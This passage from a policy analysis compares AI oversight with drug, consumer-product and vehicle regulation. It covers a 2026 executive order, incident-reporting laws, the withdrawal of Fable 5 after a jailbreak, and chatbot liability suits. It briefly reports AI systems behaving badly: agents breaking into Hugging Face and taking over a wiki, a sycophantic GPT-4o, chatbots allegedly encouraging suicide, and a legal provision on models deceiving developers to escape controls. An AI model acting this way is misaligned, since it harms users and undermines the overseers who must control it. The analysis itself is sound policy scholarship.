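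The result is weak evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain them. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project. However, the eight-week limit may have made the work harder.

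The finding also becomes outdated as new models are released, whereas a drug tested in 2025 is still the same molecule today. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the 28th of the 39 sessions, so participants had it for less than a third of the trial. The study was published almost six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Anthropic is unsure whether its current models can help experts with dangerous research, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

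A regulator that required a trial like this for every model would often get the results after the developer had replaced the model. Trials may be more useful for checking the cheaper tests. If a written test reliably predicted what beginners achieved in the laboratory, the regulator could run it on each new model in days and repeat the full trial occasionally to check that the test was still accurate.

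### The order of 2 June 2026

The US government has come closest to reviewing models before release with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

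The order also calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers can choose those partners together with the government. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

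On paper, the order is much weaker than drug approval. The FDA has 30 days in which it can stop a trial from starting, while the order gives the NSA no power to stop anything. The order is also much narrower, because its tests cover hacking and leave out biological weapons, bad advice to people in distress and nearly everything else in the incident records.

The administration finished the framework by its early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration then declined to publish the framework, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

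According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes models with public weights, whose release developers cannot undo. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets the government test a realistic product, but too late to address the risks of internal use that concern METR.

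The government has some reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. A drug company knows what the FDA will ask for and can plan its trials accordingly.

### From request to permission

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned when the order came out that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards. The firm was thinking of gradual pressure on companies that stayed out, but events moved faster than that.

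On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which led Anthropic to shut them down. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared the wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and argues that the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer. That is a plausible explanation of OpenAI's behaviour, but the company had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and nobody has shown that it would have refused the request if Anthropic had not faced controls.

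In late June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that officials were also pressing Meta to join the reviews. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations got early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made for themselves. A White House official, however, said that the government does not approve releases.

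Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an open one. The government had published no standard for what makes a model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. According to Cato, officials justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and no expert report, and the company had to negotiate in private to have them lifted. Cato thinks the FDA can also be slow or political, but that it has to give technical reasons that others can examine and appeal against, within limits Congress has set.

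Cato prefers a formal system to this one even though it opposes FDA-style approval for AI. The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the same informal power to favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left out open-source developers when they showed it to companies.

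Some changes would not need a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that models be assessed independently by research centres that already work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. It also proposes that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

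According to Just Security, the president could not have created a compulsory system without either existing legal authority, which the order does not claim, or a new act of Congress. Courts may also treat what a model writes as protected speech, in which case a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided that the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. It also suggests that Congress might be able to overturn the restriction.

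A statute would require officials to give reasons, but they would still not know which tests predict a catastrophe, and a judge reviewing a refusal would face the same gap in the evidence that Carpenter and Ezell describe. A temporary restriction requires less scientific evidence than full approval. The government would have to point to a particular danger, such as a way around Fable's safeguards, whereas a developer seeking approval would have to show that a model with a billion possible users is safe in general.

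## Monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal after release

A government cannot restrict a dangerous product already in use until somebody notices the danger. For medicines, regulators look for such dangers through post-market surveillance, the organised collection and study of harms from a product on sale. They have done this for decades, yet a painkiller that caused heart attacks stayed on the market for more than five years. AI developers can watch people use their products far more closely than drug companies can, but they know much less about what happens to those people afterwards.

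### How regulators find a drug's hidden harms

American doctors and patients can report suspected harm from a medicine to the FDA, and drug companies must pass on reports of serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. Such reporting works well when the harm is very rare without the drug. Severely shortened limbs were so unusual in babies before thalidomide that a few doctors who saw several cases could raise the alarm.

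Reports work badly when the harm is common. If a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller. Reports also can't give a rate, because they don't show how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. Analysts therefore check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusual share of a drug's reports:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that concern the harm ÷ share of other drugs' reports that concern it

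Suppose heart attacks make up 6 per cent of the reports about a new painkiller and 2 per cent of the reports about other drugs. The ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate, but the painkiller's users may simply be older, or a newspaper story may have prompted more doctors to report heart attacks among them.

Health records are better evidence, because they show who took the drug and who later fell ill. Analysts add up the time that all the patients spent on the drug and work out how many cases they would expect anyway:

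expected cases = total years of use × usual rate of the illness

If the observed number is clearly higher, they check whether the patients were already at greater risk, ideally by comparing them with similar people who took a different drug for the same condition. A randomized trial is the best way to find out. The regulator can then add a warning to the label, limit who can get the drug or seek its withdrawal.

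### Five years of Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Its main selling point was that it did less damage to the stomach than older drugs. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) confirmed this in a trial with 8,076 arthritis patients, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. But 0.4 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller.

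Patients in the trial had more heart problems on Vioxx than on naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which cleared its drug. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

The answer came from a trial that Merck ran for a different purpose, to test whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) prevented growths in the bowel. The trial compared the drug with a dummy pill in 2,586 people. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) counted their heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems.

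| Group | People with a clotting problem | Total years of follow-up | Rate per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 46 | 3,059 | 1.50 |
| Dummy pill | 26 | 3,327 | 0.78 |

At the placebo rate, the Vioxx group would have had about 24 cases (3,059 × 0.0078). It had 46, which is 1.92 times as many, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

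The difference between the groups was 0.72 cases per 100 patient-years, or one extra case for every 139 people who took the drug for a year. A doctor with ten patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra case in about 14 years, and even a very conscientious doctor could not have picked it out from the heart attacks that would have happened anyway.

Health records could reveal the heart risk from Vioxx. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health provider in California. People on Vioxx were 1.59 times as likely to develop serious heart disease as people on celecoxib, a similar drug (plausible range 1.10 to 2.32). The study found no sign that naproxen protected the heart. In a rough projection onto the whole market, Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx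 had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Their records ended in 2001, so somebody could have done much of this analysis well before the withdrawal.

### What AI developers can see

A developer that hosts its own model processes every request and answer, so it can monitor use directly, whereas Merck could not watch customers take its pills. Filters check conversations as they happen, and other software later searches for suspicious patterns across accounts. Investigators then ban users and publish some of the cases, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the hackers and propagandists they caught. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this requirement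 hurts its relations with customers.

Published threat reports contain useful detail and can warn other companies, but like doctors' reports of side effects, they can't show how often a problem occurs. The Kaiser researchers had records of both prescriptions and heart attacks, whereas a developer's records usually end with the conversation. OpenAI can estimate how many users show signs of suicidal intent, but it can't see which of them later go to hospital.

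*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should combine information about which businesses have built a model into their products, what people use those products for, and what harm follows. Much of the data it suggests collecting is simple, such as the amount of use by industry and region, or how often an application lets a model use tools like a web browser.

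Suppose job applicants complain that recruitment software rejects people with foreign-sounding names. Based on the complaints alone, a regulator might investigate one employer. If usage data showed that half the employers in the industry relied on the same model, investigating the developer would make more sense. Stein and colleagues similarly point out that heavy reliance on a few recruitment systems could cause the same discrimination at many companies.

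Their evidence that this works comes from other industries, and they describe it as partial. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action, and accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They admit that nobody knows in advance which reporting system will work best for AI. They suggest that governments start cheaply by collecting public reports of harm, then consider compulsory reporting. Voluntary reporting could give a skewed picture, because companies on good terms with the government may supply most of the information.

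### Who must report an incident, and how fast

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but only two of the four main duties were in force in early December 2026.

| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Yes, since August 2025 |
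| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Serious incidents | National market regulators, or the AI Office in some cases | Normally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No; starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
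| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No; starts on 1 January 2027 |

The most detailed deadlines are in European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) A developer that has signed must send its first report within:

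- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer plans to do. The analysis of the underlying cause can follow. The developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also look for incidents itself, in sources such as police reports, social media and incident databases.

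Most of the relevant developers have signed the voluntary code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties. It can demand information, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer might worry that reporting an incident will get its model taken off the market. The Commission has tried to reduce that fear by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

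Article 73 applies to the finished system, so the reporting duty may fall on an integrator. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected guidance on the article to apply from August 2026. The EU has since delayed the rules, as Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* explains. The duty will start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that makes both the model and the system will usually report to the AI Office.

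From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. A general image tool can fall under the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct observed or reported misuse. A company that ignored complaints like those about Grok could therefore lose the right to offer its tool in Europe.

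California's law covers far fewer events. It requires a report if the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model kills or injures someone, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It also requires one if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

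Under New York's RAISE Act, incident reports must indicate whether the incident involved internal use, and members of the public can also submit reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, explains that only the attorney general will be able to enforce the act, since people who suffer harm can't sue under it.

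Under these definitions, if a chatbot reinforced a European user's delusions and the user attempted suicide, a developer that had signed the code would have 15 days to report it once the developer reasonably suspected a connection. California would not require a report, because harm to one person is far below its threshold for a catastrophe. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was physically hurt, so the break-in would probably count under California's law only if the models had also deceived OpenAI.

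The code sensibly lets developers add similar incidents to the first report instead of filing new ones, so the authorities still learn of them. OpenAI, by contrast, said nothing publicly about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki because the event resembled others it had disclosed.

All these deadlines depend on the developer knowing about the incident. Anthropic found a break-in from April only when it searched its records in July, so even a two-day deadline would not have produced a report in April. Doctors likewise had no reason to suspect Vioxx in any particular case, which was a bigger problem than slow paperwork.

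### Why AI has no equivalent of the Vioxx study

To repeat the Kaiser analysis for a chatbot, researchers would first need to know how many people were exposed to the risk, meaning how many discussed medication with a particular version of the model. The total number of users is a poor substitute because it includes people who never discussed medication. Developers could estimate the number exposed from their logs, but they rarely publish such figures.

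Researchers would also need a comparison group. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 240,000 cases a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1 per cent, it would cause 2,400 more, but doctors could not tell those patients from the others. Without a comparison group, even thousands of anecdotes would not show whether the chatbot caused many cases, caused none or prevented some.

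A staged release could supply the comparison if the developer chose at random which users got the new version first. Any difference between the groups could then show the version's effect. The developer would need to measure users' health or finances as well as whether they liked the answers. It would also need a large trial, because a 1 per cent increase in a rare illness is very hard to detect.

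Tracing a harm to an AI model is often harder than tracing one to a drug. A prescription records the patient, drug, dose and date, but a cloned voice on the telephone doesn't identify the software that made it. Stein and colleagues recommend watermarks in AI output, records of where content came from, and identifiers that show when someone is dealing with an AI agent and which developer is responsible. These would help with honest users and large companies, but criminals can choose tools that leave no such traces.

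Finally, outsiders would need access to very private conversations. Stein and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their chat logs or using methods that hide users' identities. But donors may differ from other users, and people in crisis seem unlikely to volunteer. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training does, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

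American drug regulation suggests a way to solve part of this problem. After Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching health records, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health providers keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and return summary results. AI developers could do the same with usage data, so that a regulator could learn how many people had asked about stopping a medicine, without access to anyone's messages. An independent auditor would have to check the results, since the developers would be counting their own failures. Researchers would still need to link the usage data to medical records to study what happened to the users.

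### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to vetted partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably couldn't prevent every narrower jailbreak.

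By Friday the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Accounts of that day conflict. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company says that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

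At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Both were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models kept working.

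Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the decision to a fear that a Chinese organisation had already gained access to Mythos. China could then have used the model's answers to train a copy.

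Lutnick based the order on a power in a 2018 law that the department had never used, according to an export-control expert. Other experts doubted that the power covered a model that people use over the internet, because the model itself doesn't leave the country. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said that this kind of letter did not require them to.

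Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that developers could release almost no new frontier models under that standard. It also said that Fable had found only minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

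*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company describing its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. If so, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to limit what attackers could do.

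Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, a much more serious claim, but they have published no evidence for it. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the jailbreak, though most of it comes from Anthropic. It can't show whether the fear of Chinese access was justified.

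The government let about 100 American organisations resume using Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

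As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had another reason to settle, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial found extra heart attacks and strokes, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable after a demonstration of what an attacker might do, and nobody has identified a victim. Acting before anyone gets hurt can be right if a new ability could cause a disaster. But the decision then depends on estimating how dangerous the ability is, and in June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to do that.

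### A scale for safeguard failures

Anthropic has since drafted such a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates each jailbreak that could help hackers from CJS-0, which needs no response on safety grounds, to CJS-4, which is critical. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores for four things:

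- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it if it seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has, it rates CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

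Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. Finding it today would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it.

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would also rate CJS-0, because other models could do the same things. An official who believed the jailbreak opened up all of Mythos's abilities would rate it near the top of the scale. Although the scale would not have settled this dispute, it would have made clear that the question to test was what Fable could do after the jailbreak that other models could not.

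Because the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools already available, the same behaviour gets a lower rating as rival models improve, even though attackers have become more capable overall. Each developer could then point to the others' models and decide that its own safeguard failure hardly mattered. Each would often be right about its own model, so somebody would have to assess the risk from all of them together. The scale also covers only hacking, and there is no comparable one for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. It is still a draft, and the companies writing it will have their own models rated on it.

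### What switching a model off can undo

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a company can withdraw almost any other product. Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos in under seven hours, and OpenAI needed about a day to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, by contrast, patients still had pills at home and had to hear the news and stop taking them.

The drawback of fast withdrawal is that everyone who depends on the model loses it at the same moment. The National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and so did organisations that were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only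 organisations that urgently needed to test their systems. That is an overstatement if hostile governments were also using the models, but attackers had alternatives, because Chinese models with public weights were starting to show similar abilities.

Withdrawing a model will cause more disruption as more businesses build their work around a few models. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments track how often models are unavailable, as British regulators do with payment services. Developers can limit the disruption by keeping an older version running, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Integrators can test a second model in advance. Without such preparations, a regulator might hesitate to withdraw a faulty model because too many hospitals or banks rely on it.

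Switching off a model also can't take back what it has already produced. The engineers in Yemen kept the simulation software they had built with Claude's help. The people shown in Grok's fake images can't be sure that every copy has been deleted. Any model that a rival has trained on a withdrawn model's answers will keep working.

Downloaded model weights are the hardest to withdraw because a developer can take down the official download but not the copies that other people already have, even if the European Commission requests a recall. They are also harder to monitor. Stein and colleagues explain that a cloud company that runs the model for customers can still collect data on its use, but people who run it on their own machines are scattered and hard to count.

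Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after assessing 20 ways to monitor and control AI models in use. Working commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but it relies mainly on the cooperation of the company running the model. None is adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself, and further training can remove safeguards built into the weights. The ratings are largely one researcher's, though a second person checked seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

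Like published model weights, an escaped pathogen can't be recalled, but health officials can sometimes stop it from spreading, as they did with SARS in Beijing. Copies of a model are harder to trace than infections, because infected people fall ill and may go to a doctor, while someone with a copy may have every reason to hide it. On the other hand, weights don't spread unless people copy them, and the largest models need expensive computers that few people own. Before publishing weights, a developer can learn a good deal by hosting the model and watching how people use it, while it can still switch the model off.

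## Defects, recalls and liability on the consumer-product model

A company can sell a new toaster in the United States without anyone's permission. The same is true of most consumer goods, which the law regulates mainly through safety standards, recalls and lawsuits. Developers already release frontier models largely on their own judgement, so applying consumer-product law to AI would disrupt them less than requiring approval before sale.

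### How dangerous products leave the shops

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency for household goods, can set compulsory standards but must rely on voluntary industry standards where those work and companies follow them. Independent laboratories have to test most children's products before sale. For other goods, a company's most important duty is to report defects. If it learns of one that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission within 24 hours, though it may first take about ten working days to investigate an unclear report. The company and the commission then usually negotiate a recall, because the commission can order one only after a formal hearing.

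The consumer-product model can fail when a company is late to report a defect, as Peloton was with its Tread+ treadmill. By the time Peloton told the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission about the problem, it had received more than 150 reports of the machine pulling people, pets or objects under its rear, and a child had died. The company at first resisted the commission's public warning. It recalled about 125,000 treadmills in May 2021 and later paid a penalty of about $19 million for the late report.

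The statute covers "articles", and the commission has traditionally applied it to physical goods. A chatbot maker with 150 similar complaints would therefore have no clear duty to report them.

### Two million cars and one download

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards. If they find a safety defect, they must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, tell owners and fix it free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the car stays where it is.

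In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

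The Tesla recall is the closest precedent for correcting an AI model already in use. The fault was in software, and Tesla could change every connected car remotely. The case also involved foreseeable misuse, since Tesla told drivers to watch the road but NHTSA still expected the design to allow for drivers who didn't. Chatbot safeguards likewise have to allow for people who ignore the terms of use.

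OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update far faster than Tesla corrected Autopilot, and did so without a regulator. But Tesla's recall produced a public filing that identified the defect, the affected cars and the remedy, and NHTSA could then check whether the remedy worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation because some updated cars had crashed. The agency also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse part of it. OpenAI published a candid account of its fault, but the company decided what to include, and no safety agency checked the fix.

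### What counts as a defect

Recalls protect future users, while product liability makes a company pay people its product has already injured. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Tech Policy Press) sorts liability claims into faulty manufacture, faulty design and failure to warn of a risk. The person suing may argue negligence, meaning that the company was careless. Under strict liability, they have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, however careful the company was.

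A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from the maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. Such defects are rare in AI models because every user of a version gets the same model. The nearest example may be Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Most lawsuits over chatbots instead concern design and warnings.

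### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and killed himself the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that Sewell had become dependent on the app, that characters had sexual conversations with him, and that he was messaging one of them moments before his death.

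In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused the companies' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy. She therefore made no finding on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

Conway held that the app is a product for claims that arise from its design, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design faults included a lack of age checks, characters programmed to stutter and hesitate like people, and no way for users to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that Sewell could have had the harmful conversations only because of these choices. The claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices also survived, while a claim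 for deliberately inflicting emotional distress did not. On negligence, Conway found that the company owed a duty because, by releasing the app to the public, it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.

Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the terms do not appear in the court documents.

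The May 2025 ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement prevented an appeal court from reviewing it, but lawyers still cite it widely. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats it as an extension to chatbots of earlier rulings on the design of social media. In March 2026, juries or judges in New Mexico and California found companies in those social media cases liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is more sceptical and warns that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end.

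### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. Their claims include strict liability, negligence and wrongful death.

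OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm. The chat logs can show how often ChatGPT recommended help, but it is harder to judge from them whether those replies made up for the others.

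The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 similar ones and paused them all until they had a trial judge. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the Raines had no verdict, and no court had found that ChatGPT was defective or had caused Adam's death.

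The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped intend to prove that ChatGPT's design is faulty because its lasting memory of personal details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability make people psychologically dependent on it. In the Raine case, they can't rely on the widely criticized GPT-4o update, because Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released it. They will have to show that an earlier version, which drew far fewer complaints, was also unreasonably dangerous.

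### Product or speech

In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Character Technologies had argued in the Garcia case that its app was a service, that product law doesn't cover ideas, and that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive what the chatbot writes, according to the lecture slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

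Older cases give some support to both sides. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after two people relied on its mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court treated the book's contents as ideas and distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. A chatbot is closer to the book when it discusses philosophy and to the chart when it calculates a dose of medicine.

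Conway's distinction between design and content is useful for features such as age checks, which do not depend on any particular message. It is much harder to apply to sycophancy, because OpenAI's training produced the tendency to flatter, but users encounter it only as words. A court that excluded everything a chatbot writes would therefore exclude one of its most important design faults.

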